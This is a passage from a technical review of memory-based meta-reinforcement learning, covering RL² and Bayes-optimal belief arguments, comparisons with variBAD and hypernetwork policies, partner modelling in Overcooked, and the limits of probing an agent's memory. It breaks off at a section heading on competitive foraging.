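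The reward has to be among the inputs, as Wang and colleagues showed on bandits. In a bandit, the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. Their agent had an LSTM with 48 units and trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. With its weights frozen, it did better on new bandits than Thompson sampling. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance, since nothing else in a bandit reveals which arm is good. These results are averages over the best 5 of 100 settings, so a typical run may do worse.

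Duan and colleagues used more arms and longer trials. The table gives average total reward. The greedy strategy always picks the arm with the best record so far. The Gittins index strategy picks the arm with the highest score, where the score includes the value of learning more about that arm. This is Bayes-optimal if the bandit goes on forever and later rewards count for less, so another method can beat it slightly in a short bandit.

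| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the hand-designed methods in short trials but fell behind in the longest. The same happened on random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best of six other methods, but over 100 episodes it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974.

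To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy on the hardest bandits, and it matched that strategy's reward. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

### Why maximising return leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a network trained this way should behave as if it were computing beliefs. Let $\theta$ be the hidden task, drawn from the training distribution $p(\theta)$, and let $h$ be the agent's history so far. Training maximises

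$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid\theta,\pi\big]$$

where $R$ is the return over the whole trial. The policy receives $h$ but not $\theta$, so it has to treat all tasks that produce the same history alike. Among the training runs that reach history $h$, task $\theta$ occurs with frequency $p(\theta\mid h)$, which is exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. The best action after $h$ is therefore

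$$a^*(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid h)\,Q(h,a,\theta)$$

where $Q(h,a,\theta)$ is the expected return in task $\theta$ from taking action $a$ and acting optimally on the growing history afterwards. This is the definition of the Bayes-optimal policy. It includes the value of information, because $Q$ counts rewards that the agent earns later by using what it learned.

Of every 1,000 training episodes of the signal problem in which the agent buys at least two signals, an average of 340 begin with two signals for left. The left exit is good in 320 of these and the right exit in 20, so leaving by the left exit gives an average reward of 300/340, or 0.882. This is the expected reward for an agent that believes the left exit is good with probability 0.941. Nobody has to apply Bayes' rule to get this average, because the episodes already occur in the right proportions.

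According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the argument requires a sufficiently expressive network and an optimisation procedure that finds the global optimum. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the same two conditions for networks that predict sequences. Ortega and colleagues add that the memory must be large enough to hold everything relevant about the past.

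Finding the optimum is the hardest of these to guarantee. An untrained agent that buys one signal and ignores it averages a return of −0.05, while one that picks an exit immediately averages 0. Training therefore discourages the agent from buying signals until it has learned to follow them, but it can only learn to follow them by buying some.

The test tasks must also come from the training distribution. Suppose the left exit was good in 80% of training episodes. The optimal agent would then start with a belief of 0.80 in left, leave by the left exit when left was one signal ahead, and leave by the right exit only when right was three ahead. If the exits were equally likely to be good at test time, this agent would earn 0.618 instead of 0.735 because its prior would be wrong. Episodes longer than those in training can also lower return, because the network may reach memory states that never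 occurred in training. RL²'s falling return after the fourth episode on variBAD's gridworld is consistent with this.

The argument depends on training for return. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to imitate an expert who knows the task. The network learns to pick each action with the probability that the expert would pick it, given the history, which amounts to posterior sampling. On the signal problem, it would therefore never buy a signal. Imitation worked for Duan and colleagues because their teacher, the Gittins strategy, did not know which arm was best any more than the network did.

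### Comparing a network with the exact solution

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, a network predicted the next observation in a random sequence, such as tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every task lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten LSTM networks on each.

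For the prediction tasks, they gave a network and the exact Bayesian solution the same sequences and measured the divergence between the two sets of predictions. Bandits can have several optimal policies, so for those tasks they compared average reward instead of actions. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal solutions.

The prediction tasks are a stronger test than a short bandit, which does little to separate good strategies from mediocre ones. In Duan and colleagues' experiments with five arms and ten pulls, the greedy strategy earned as much as the Gittins index.

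Two agents can behave similarly while storing different information, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They treated each agent as a state machine, which updates its state after every input and produces an output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if every state of $N$ can be mapped to a state of $M$ so that, after any sequence of inputs, the states still correspond and the outputs agree. If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation.

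The states of a neural network are long lists of numbers, so Mikulik and colleagues used an approximate version. They ran both agents on the same histories and trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's. They then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much an agent's output changed when it continued from a translated state instead of its own.

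Mapping the trained network's states to those of the exact solution worked well, but the reverse often did not, probably because the network stored more than it needed. In the signal problem, the sequences left–right–left and right–left–left both put left one signal ahead, so an exact solution is in the same state after either. A recurrent network may end up in two different states. Both map easily to "left one ahead", but mapping back requires the order of the signals, which the exact solution's state doesn't include. Keeping this extra detail doesn't reduce return, so training doesn't remove it.

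Ortega and colleagues had predicted this. They plotted the memory states of a 20-cell LSTM that predicted coin tosses, and the states formed nearly the same grid as the counts of heads and tails in the exact solution. But they warned that the objective doesn't favour the smallest possible memory, and that training runs with different starting weights can produce different machines.

Mikulik and colleagues also found that the memory of an untrained network could often be translated into the exact solution's states with little error. In a large random network, each history tends to produce its own memory state, so a good enough translator can recover almost anything from it. Finding a belief in an agent's memory with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training put the belief there, unless the same probe does worse on an untrained network.

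These conditions were favorable to the theory. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that the networks' memory was reset whenever the task changed, so the networks never had to detect a change. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

### What prediction changes

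In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to harder tasks and asked whether a prediction loss would produce a more compact memory. Their predictive agent works much like variBAD, except that its decoder predicts only the next observation and reward. For comparison, they trained an RL² agent without the decoder but with the same other layers, including a narrow one between memory and policy where a compact belief could form.

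RL² and the predictive agent both came close to the Bayes-optimal return on ordinary bandits, bandits whose arms change over time, most versions of the tiger problem, and a task where a cart must find a hidden goal. On these tasks, however, the predictive agent's narrow layer was much closer to the exact belief than RL²'s. The two layers were the same size, so limited capacity does not explain the difference.

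Returns differed on two tasks. One was the tiger problem with a moving tiger and unreliable hearing, where only the predictive agent came close to the optimum. The other was an "oracle bandit" with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The last arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means the third arm is the good one. Pulling the oracle gives 0.55 on average, while picking one of the first ten at random gives 1.4, so the agent gives up 0.85 on average to learn with certainty which arm is best.

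RL² learned to pull the oracle first but then failed to use the answer consistently. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to inadequate representation learning, and RL² may have struggled to learn what each of the ten payoffs meant. A prediction loss should help most here, because whenever the agent pulls an arm after consulting the oracle, the payoff provides a training signal about whether the encoder had identified the right arm, even if the policy is still poor.

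The predictive agent also did better after some changes to the task. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving tiger with hearing that was right 70% of the time, then tested them at 80%. The predictive agent scored −15.9, close to the optimum, while RL² scored −25.6. In another test, they trained the agents on oracle bandits where the good arm was always among the first five, then continued training with it among the other five. The predictive agent learned the new version faster.

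They also let the gradient of return train the encoder, and concluded that this did not improve the belief further. Their figures show one exception, on the ordinary bandit, where joint training brought the narrow layer slightly closer to the exact belief on all four of their measures. On the oracle bandit, joint training made the outputs match less well, and dropping the Kullback–Leibler penalty worsened the match far more.

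A compact belief is easier to inspect and may transfer better, but it made no difference to return on most of these tasks. The two exceptions are good evidence that training only for return can fail even on small problems. How often it fails depends partly on how well the recurrent policy is set up.

### How much depends on implementation

Ni and colleagues argued that recurrent policies had lost many earlier comparisons because researchers had implemented them badly. They collected 21 environments from the papers that introduced six specialised methods. Some hid a robot's positions or velocities, some varied the task or the robot's physical properties, and others delayed the reward. They tried many configurations on each group of environments and reported the best single configuration for the whole group.

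"Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs" reports success in 18 of 21 environments, but this count includes some near ties. Its recurrent policy won outright in at most 17. It clearly beat VRM, a method that learns a model of the environment, on six of VRM's eight tasks, and it lost to variBAD on two other tasks.

Four choices made most of the difference.

The most consistent improvement came from using separate recurrent encoders for the policy and for the critic, the network that estimates future return. When the two shared an encoder, the agent failed to learn either of two simple test tasks, probably because the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's and dominated training.

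Ni and colleagues also used off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience, whereas most earlier baselines used on-policy ones such as PPO. The other two choices were the inputs and the context length, the number of steps of history the network trains on at once. The table shows the effect of changing one setting. They chose the environments where each change made the largest difference, so these are extreme cases.

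| Change | Environment | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the inputs | Walker with hidden velocities | 982 | 1,345 |
| Replace one off-policy algorithm (TD3) with another (SAC) | Ant with hidden velocities | 311 | 2,124 |
| Shorten the context from 64 steps to 5 | Walker with hidden positions | 121 | 264 |
| Lengthen the context from 64 steps to 400 | Cheetah with unknown target speed | −85.2 | −74.6 |

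No single context length was best everywhere, but 64 steps was a good starting point. Using an LSTM or a GRU, a similar recurrent network, made little difference.

The results against variBAD were mixed. The recurrent policy beat an off-policy version of variBAD at finding a goal on a semicircle and at navigating in wind. It also beat the original on-policy variBAD on the cheetah direction task, but lost to it on the ant and humanoid direction tasks. Ni and colleagues attribute these losses to the learning algorithm, because on-policy methods also do better on those two tasks when the agent is told the direction. That explanation is reasonable, but the algorithms also differed on the cheetah task, so it could apply to the recurrent policy's win there too.

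Ni and colleagues also compared their recurrent policy with "oracle" policies that received the hidden information directly. The oracles should have done at least as well as any policy that had to infer this information, but they often did worse than the recurrent policy. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the settings, which they had tuned for the recurrent policy and reused for the oracles. If so, tuning could easily matter more than the choice between two ways of inferring the hidden information.

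Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*. Ni and colleagues had used extra computation to tune the recurrent policy's architecture, inputs, context length and algorithm, but had taken the rival methods' results or settings from the original papers. On tasks with unknown rewards or dynamics, they had also compared it with only one method designed for such tasks, variBAD. The recurrent policy beat variBAD on one of the four harder MuJoCo tasks in that comparison, roughly tied on another and clearly lost on two.

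### A memory that writes the policy's weights

Beck and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison, in which recurrent policies did even better. They tuned every method the same way, trying five learning rates with three seeds each, and took the remaining settings from earlier work on explicit inference, which should have favoured the explicit-inference methods.

Their recurrent policy used a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. In RL², the policy network has fixed weights and receives the memory as an input. In Beck and colleagues' version, the memory goes into the hypernetwork, which writes all the weights and biases $\phi$ of a small policy network. That network then chooses an action from the current state alone:

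$$\phi_t = g\big(\mathrm{RNN}(\tau_{:t})\big),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_{\phi_t}(a\mid s_t)$$

Here $\tau_{:t}$ is the history and $g$ is the hypernetwork. Training for return adjusts both the recurrent network and $g$.

A hypernetwork can help when tasks require opposite responses to the same state. Suppose the state is a single number $s$, and the right action is $a=s$ in one task and $a=-s$ in another. A single linear layer that receives the memory $m$ as an extra input computes $a=ws+vm+b$, so the memory can shift the action but can't reverse the response to $s$. A hypernetwork can set $w$ to 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An ordinary network with more layers can also learn the reversal, but it has to do so with weights shared across all tasks.

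Hypernetworks can be hard to train. Beck and colleagues initialized the last layer of $g$ with zero weights and nonzero biases, so that it produced the same policy for every history at first and differences emerged gradually during training. With a standard initialization, the hypernetwork performed badly on the task where they tested this.

The four competing methods inferred the task explicitly. The simplest learned to predict a task description that the designers supplied during training. A more refined version first trained a separate policy that received this description, to learn which parts mattered, and then learned to infer those parts. The strongest version of this kind added a hypernetwork, started from the separate policy's weights and also used its data. The fourth method was variBAD with a hypernetwork. Three of the four therefore had privileged information during training that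 the recurrent policy lacked.

| Tasks | Result for the recurrent hypernetwork |
|---|---|
| Three versions of variBAD's gridworld | Highest return and fastest learning |
| Cheetah direction, ant direction | Highest return by a wide margin |
| Cheetah with unknown target speed | About equal, with a slight lead |
| Walker with 65 unknown physical parameters | About equal, slightly behind two rivals |
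| Minecraft memory task | Higher return than variBAD with a hypernetwork, the only rival tested |

Beck and colleagues designed one gridworld to be difficult for their own method, the recurrent hypernetwork, but it still learned fastest. The goal was visible only in the first step of each episode, so a task-inference loss would directly train the agent to remember it, while a policy trained only for return had to learn that remembering it was useful.

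In the Minecraft task, the agent sees a red or green signal, passes through 16 rooms and then has to turn left or right depending on the signal. The recurrent hypernetwork learned to do this reliably within two episodes, while variBAD with a hypernetwork learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably remember the signal.

Three seeds is a small sample, and the plots used 68% confidence intervals, which make differences look clearer than the usual 95% intervals would. The wide margins on the direction tasks probably do not depend on these choices. On Meta-World's ML10 benchmark, the recurrent hypernetwork succeeded on 17% of the test tasks and variBAD with a hypernetwork on 14%, but the results were far too noisy to rank the two methods. Three runs of the variBAD version ended with returns of 32.8, 3.3 and 18.9. An earlier study had found the opposite order, also without statistical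 significance.

The plain recurrent policy was a weak baseline in Beck and colleagues' experiments, especially on MuJoCo, so their results do not support RL² as researchers usually implement it. It did poorly partly because it received the current state only through its memory. Passing the state to the policy directly was enough to match the hypernetwork on the ant direction and cheetah speed tasks, but not on the others.

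Some of the explicit-inference methods also had hypernetworks, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the results. When Beck and colleagues added an inference loss to the recurrent hypernetwork on the gridworld, return fell with every inference target they tried, and changing the loss's weight made little difference. DVRL had combined the two losses because each was expected to improve the memory. Here they seem to have interfered with each other, although one gridworld isn't enough to show whether they generally do.

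### Larger agents and newer memories

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) applies the RL² idea on a much larger scale. It uses a transformer as its memory and trains on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. With its weights frozen, it can improve at new tasks in that world over a few attempts, about as quickly as people do.

Hoppmann and Scholz trace the development of memory-based agents from RL² to the Adaptive Agent, and discuss two techniques that helped the Adaptive Agent scale. An automated curriculum keeps choosing training tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current level. In distillation, a new agent begins by imitating an already trained one.

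The curriculum and distillation both complicate the theoretical argument. A curriculum changes how often each task occurs in training, which changes the prior the agent learns, as in the example where the left exit was good 80% of the time. Distillation adds a loss besides return. The Adaptive Agent shows that adaptation through memory can work across a huge range of tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of training for return.

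Transformers are also expensive, because each new step has to attend to all earlier ones. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, proposed a much simpler memory for tasks that stay fixed. A network $E$ turns each transition $x_i$, meaning a state, action, reward and next state, into a vector, and the memory is the sum of these vectors:

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}E(x_i)$$

The belief about a fixed task depends on which transitions occurred but not on their order, and the same is true of this sum. In the signal problem, $E$ could output +1 for left and −1 for right, and $m_t$ would then be left's lead over right. Left–right–left and right–left–left must produce the same memory, so using a sum removes one source of the unneeded detail that Mikulik and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

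Hwang and colleagues prove that a large enough memory of this kind can support the optimal policy. They trained it only for return and compared it with an LSTM and a transformer, using the same policy networks and memory size for all three. The sum performed about as well as the others on MuJoCo and better on the ten ML10 training tasks. They also tested long corridors where the agent has to use information at the far end. When the agent received the information without effort, the sum and the transformer both solved corridors of up to 600 steps, while the LSTM did worse as the corridors got longer. When the agent had to fetch the information first, the sum did best overall. The corridor figures are the better of only two runs, and they did not compare their method with variBAD or any other form of explicit inference.

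MATE builds in an assumption about the hidden information without adding a loss to infer it. The drawback is that its sum can't give older evidence less weight based on its position in the sequence, so MATE would fail when the exits in the signal problem swap places.

In *METTA* (October 2026), Najar, Hasani and colleagues reported success rates above 50% on the unfamiliar test tasks of both ML10 and ML45. VariBAD reached 10% on the ML10 test tasks in experiments by Soufi Enavati and colleagues.

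METTA's memory within an episode is itself a small model $f_M$ that keeps learning while the agent acts. At each step, the agent computes two vectors from its latest experience, $k$ and $v$, and adjusts the memory's weights $M$ so that it predicts $v$ from $k$ a little better:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\big\|f_M(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2$$

As an example, let the memory be a single weight $M$ that starts at 0, with $f_M(k)=Mk$ and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.5. Receiving $k=1$ and $v=1$ twice moves the weight to 0.5 and then 0.75. At the end of each episode the agent stores a summary, and in later episodes it uses attention to retrieve the relevant summaries. This addresses a weakness of RL² in variBAD's experiments, where its return on the cheetah speed task dropped at the start of each episode. METTA did well on that task from the first episode and stayed stable afterwards.

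PPO trains the whole agent for return, including the networks that compute $k$ and $v$, so return determines what METTA learns to predict while it acts. Although it makes predictions, METTA is closer to RL² than to variBAD because it has no decoder for the task's rewards or dynamics and no component designated as a belief.

The results for GLiBRL, which computes an exact posterior for a linear model, favour an explicit posterior instead. In You and Kurniawati's experiments, it had the best overall results on MuJoCo and Meta-World against eight other methods. METTA beat seven of the same methods: RL², variBAD, PEARL, MAML and three transformer agents called AMAGO, TrMRL and ECET. Neither paper compares METTA's return-trained memory with GLiBRL's explicit posterior.

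Their published figures can't settle the question either. You and Kurniawati measured performance without any practice episodes in the new task, while METTA is designed to improve over several. Najar and colleagues also ran every competing method with the default settings from its published code, so Beck and colleagues' objection about unequal tuning applies here too.

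## Overcooked: partner models that were not built in

In Treasure Hunt, a probe could only partly identify the partner's type from RL²'s memory, so it remained unclear how much a recurrent policy learns about its partner when trained only on return. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Their agent had an ordinary recurrent network and no loss for modelling its partner. They varied how much the agent could gain from knowing its partner.

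### Partners with two speeds

The kitchen work has two subtasks: putting ingredients in the pot, and serving, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup. All partners use the same two pretrained networks, one per subtask, and differ only in how often they can act. Each partner has a cooldown for each subtask, the number of steps it waits between actions. A partner with a cooldown of 0 moves at every step, while one with a cooldown of 9 gets roughly 40 moves in a 400-step episode.

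In training, each cooldown is 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9, which gives 36 kinds of partner. In testing, each is 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Four of the 25 test pairs use only 2 and 3, so they also occur in training, and most of the others are close to training pairs.

The agent can't see the cooldowns, but it has an extra action that sets which subtask its partner works on. If the partner prepares ingredients quickly but serves slowly, the agent should keep the partner at the pot and do the serving itself.

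The agent's memory is a GRU with 128 units. PPO trained the agent for 15 million steps on the shared reward for each delivered soup. For the first 5 million steps, the agent also received small, shrinking rewards for adding onions and cooking. It was never rewarded for predicting its partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five separate agents for each of five kitchens: a cramped room, two variants of it, a ring-shaped kitchen and a five-by-five room. All the kitchens were at most five tiles wide and long, and all rewarded working together. For each kitchen, they kept only the agent with the highest return, so the results show what this training can produce but not how reliably.

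The agent also had a cooldown of 2 on both subtasks. A faster agent learned a policy that ignored its partner's speeds, and a slower one struggled to learn a good policy. The experiment therefore used conditions that favoured partner modelling.

### Returns with new partners

The agent trained with varied partners earned higher returns than two simpler agents, one without memory and a recurrent one trained with a single partner. The paper plots these returns but doesn't give the numbers. The agent also allocated work better, in that the time its partners spent on each subtask was more closely related to which subtask they were faster at.

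The agent without memory is at a disadvantage because a single snapshot of the kitchen doesn't show how fast anyone is working. The result for the single-partner agent is harder to interpret. If its only partner was a good server, it may never have learned to serve well itself, so it could do badly with a slow server even if it recognised the problem.

### Taking away the agent's influence

The most informative comparison used a third agent, which trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't set a partner's subtask. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the three recurrent agents with 46 partners, for 20 episodes per partner in each kitchen. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's memory, averaged over the episode up to a given step. They used 16 of the 20 episodes to train the probes and the other four to test them.

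At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, because the agent had not yet observed its partner. Accuracy then rose for all three agents. It rose highest for the agent that had varied partners and could influence them. It was much lower for the agent that could not influence its partners, lower even than for the agent that had trained with a single partner.

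Meeting many partners was not enough to make the agent remember their speeds. With influence, the agent has to make a choice that depends directly on those speeds. Otherwise it can see where its partner is and respond to what the partner is doing now, so a record of past speed adds little. This fits the argument that training for return preserves information that changes the best action.

However, the agents also observed different things. The agent with influence could move its partner between subtasks at any time. For the agent without influence, Mon-Williams and colleagues switched the partner's subtask halfway through so that the agent could observe both speeds. Before the switch, this agent had no direct evidence of its partner's speed at the second subtask, so the probes would have done badly whatever the agent had learned to remember.

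The agent with influence must also hold in memory whatever determines its next allocation. Good allocations depend on the partner's speeds, so a probe could partly recover those speeds from the agent's plan, even if the memory held no separate estimate of them.

Missing evidence can't be the full explanation. Over the last 50 steps, when both subtasks had been visible, a two-dimensional map of the agents' memories still showed the least structure for the agent without influence. The fast agent that ignored its partner also suggests that something else contributed. A better-controlled experiment would copy the schedule of subtasks from episodes with influence into episodes without it, so that both agents saw their partners do the same work.

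### Changing the partner halfway

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent on 600-step episodes. In half of them, the partner's speeds changed at a random point between steps 180 and 420. In testing, a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving was always replaced at step 300 by one with the opposite speeds.

In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the partner's speeds changed. On average, the agent kept its partner mostly on ingredients before step 300 and mostly on serving afterwards. Its memory also moved towards the states it reached in episodes where the partner had the new speeds from the start. VariBAD's fixed task variable does not allow for this kind of change, although the Overcooked agent had trained on such changes.

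A much simpler rule could produce a similar recovery by changing the partner's subtask only when soup production slows. This rule needs some memory of recent progress but no estimate of either speed. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the agent adapts, but weaker evidence that it models its partner.

### Cooking blind

The blind agents observed only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. Their partners worked only on ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. Each of the six test partners acted randomly either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time.

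Across five kitchens, with ten seeds per pairing, blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode when trained with varied partners and 5.8 when trained with one partner. Blind agents without memory averaged 1.08.

A blind agent can still get indirect evidence about its partner. For example, if it tries to collect soup and its hands stay empty, its partner may not have filled the pot. But the test partners fell into two very different groups, so the agent needed only a rough idea of whether its partner was useful. The score of 1.08 is weak evidence about partner modelling, because an agent that sees only its own tile and remembers nothing can hardly follow a recipe.

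These agents also could not set their partner's subtask. If they did adapt to their partners, then a partner model can be useful even without control over the partner. It may be enough that the agent can choose how much of the work to do itself.

### Readable information and used information

An accurate probe shows that a network's internal state contains certain information, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, notes that when a probe is inaccurate, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

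The single-partner agent may be an example. Its training never rewarded it for telling partners apart, yet probes decoded its partners' speeds more accurately as episodes went on. Its memory probably tracked events in the kitchen, which unfold differently with a slow partner. The differences between agents are therefore more informative than the accuracy of any one probe. An untrained recurrent network would also be a harder baseline to beat than random numbers, since Mikulik and colleagues could often recover an exact belief from such a network's memory.

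Information can also affect behaviour without being easy for a probe to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from some parts of the final layer, but replacing those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing similar parts changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found and then measured performance. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the task depended on it.

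The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* has an example closer to Overcooked. Two agents each had to reach a private goal through one of three corridors without colliding. A probe of one agent's memory initially predicted the other's corridor at chance level, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.344, but the score rose to 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's memory shifted its next action slightly but did not change its longer-term behaviour. The post suggests that a policy may not use the direction a probe finds. The two agents also shared one network, which makes it harder to know whether either had inferred the other's goal from its movements.

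In the main Overcooked experiments, the evidence connecting memory to choices is behavioural. The agent tended to give partners the subtask they were faster at, and it changed the allocation when their speeds changed. Mon-Williams and colleagues report no intervention on the memory. One could test the connection by saving the memory from an episode with a fast server, loading it into an agent working with a fast preparer, and checking whether the agent now assigns the wrong subtask. They suggest transplanting memories in future work, but the aim would be to find out whether this helps an agent adapt to a partner it has met before.

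### What an explicit model might have added

Mon-Williams and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that had an explicit partner model. Their results show that a recurrent agent can adapt without such a model, but not that it adapts as well as it could. In *JaxAHT*'s tests, LIAM outperformed a recurrent PPO policy in a cramped Overcooked kitchen, so their agent may also have had room to improve.

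*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison in a different cooking game, Burrito. The agent could see only a 7-by-7 area around itself and had no control over its partner's subtask. Yang and colleagues added separate belief networks that estimated where the partner was and what it would do next. They trained these networks on privileged information about the partner's positions and actions, without passing the gradient of return into them. They also improved the model that generated training partners. The table gives average reward with 12 unfamiliar partners in the most open kitchen.

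| Change to the recurrent baseline | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 163.3 |
| Larger recurrent network | 145.8 |
| Prediction losses on the policy's own network | 88.7 |
| Separate belief networks | 183.1 |
| Better training partners | 181.6 |
| Belief networks and better training partners | 249.0 |

The belief networks added about 20 points with the original training partners, which is not a clear gain because both scores had standard errors above 10. They added 67 points with better training partners, which is much more convincing. Putting prediction losses on the policy's own network nearly halved the reward. The prediction targets were not quite the same, but the result resembles Beck and colleagues' finding that an inference loss interfered with training for return.

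Yang and colleagues also replaced the belief networks' message to the policy with zeros. The agent's actions changed most after its partner had gone out of view, and reward fell most with the partners it saw least. This shows that the policy used the message, but some of the drop in reward could come from the unfamiliar input, since the policy had trained with the message present. Substituting a message from another episode would help separate the two effects.

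An explicit model may also carry over to new tasks. The recurrent Overcooked agents each trained in one kitchen, so nobody knows whether their memory of a partner would help in another. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner as a list of things it can or can't do. The agent simulates joint plans under different lists and keeps those that fit what happened, then uses the estimate to plan the next task with the same partner. This method needs a simulator and a list of possible abilities. People were harder to model than simulated partners. In 225 Overcooked runs by 15 participants, their behaviour often differed from the single best plan, and comparing it with a variety of plausible plans gave much better estimates.

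### Playing well without tracking the opponent

Probes are indirect partly because the experimenter doesn't know what the agent should believe at each step. In *Beyond Successful Play*, a study of language models, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided this problem by using opponents whose beliefs they could calculate exactly.

The game was two-action hide-and-seek. In each round, the seeker gained 1 point if both players chose the same action and lost 1 if they didn't, and the hider got the opposite. A match lasted 50 rounds, and each test of live play used 20 matches. Some opponents followed simple rules. Others, called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2 after "theory of mind", learned during play. ToM0 estimates how often the other player picks each action, and the higher levels model players that are themselves learning. Interactive POMDPs describe this kind of nested reasoning, which here stops at a fixed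 level.

In every round, the simulator supplied the probability $q$ that the opponent would choose action 1 and the probability $b$ that the opponent assigned to the language model choosing action 1. Xie and colleagues could therefore separately score the model's play, its forecast of $q$ and its report of $b$.

These scores can differ widely. If $q$ is 0.9, a forecast of 0.55 has a squared error of 0.12 but leads to the same action as a perfect forecast, because any forecast on the correct side of 0.5 leads to the best action.

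Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on examples of good actions. Before fine-tuning, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match against ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. But a player who flips a fair coin averages 0 in this game against any opponent, so most of this improvement could come from the model becoming harder to exploit.

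Another version, trained to write out its reasoning about the opponent as well as its action, also played better. Its reports of $b$ had a mean squared error of 0.0161, worse than the 0.0105 from always answering 0.5, which involves no inference. This baseline is strong because the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 0.1 away from 0.5.

Training Qwen directly to forecast $q$ worked well as long as the prompt specified the opponent's type and settings. Without that information, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the information omitted from half the examples reduced the error by 32%, compared with the same amount of training on examples that always included it. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0, and for ToM2 they were still not clearly better than a constant forecast of 0.5.

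Tests on GPT-5.4, which the study used as its example of a frontier model, help to locate the difficulty. When the prompt contained the opponent's exact rules, the model's forecasts were almost perfect on 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules, its reports of $b$ had an error of 0.027, against 0.013 for a constant 0.5. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues replaced the model's own estimate of $b$ with the true value:

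| Belief in the prompt | Forecast error | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 0.043 | 36 of 54 |
| The true value | 0.015 | 52 of 54 |

The model could use a correct belief much better than it could infer one, but using it may not take much reasoning. A hider who expects the seeker to choose action 1 will probably choose action 0, and the model can apply that rule without modelling how the hider learns. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt.

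The 54 decisions came from only six matches, and all the results concern one very simple game. Xie and colleagues used a single training run for each fine-tuned version. But the method would transfer easily to Overcooked, where choosing the right subtask may require knowing only which of the partner's speeds is higher. If giving the recurrent agent its partner's true cooldowns barely raised its return, that would mean its memory already contained most of what it needs to allocate the work. A large rise would mean the agent could use better information about its partner but had not learned to infer it.

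## Competitive foraging: when an opponent model helps

The Overcooked agents used their memory of a partner to decide which job to give it. An agent competing for food needs to know where its opponent is heading, so that it doesn't cross the map for food that will be gone when it arrives. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) gave an agent an explicit model of its opponent's destination and studied when this raises return. The paper came out in October 2026, ahead of a conference in May 2027.

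### The game

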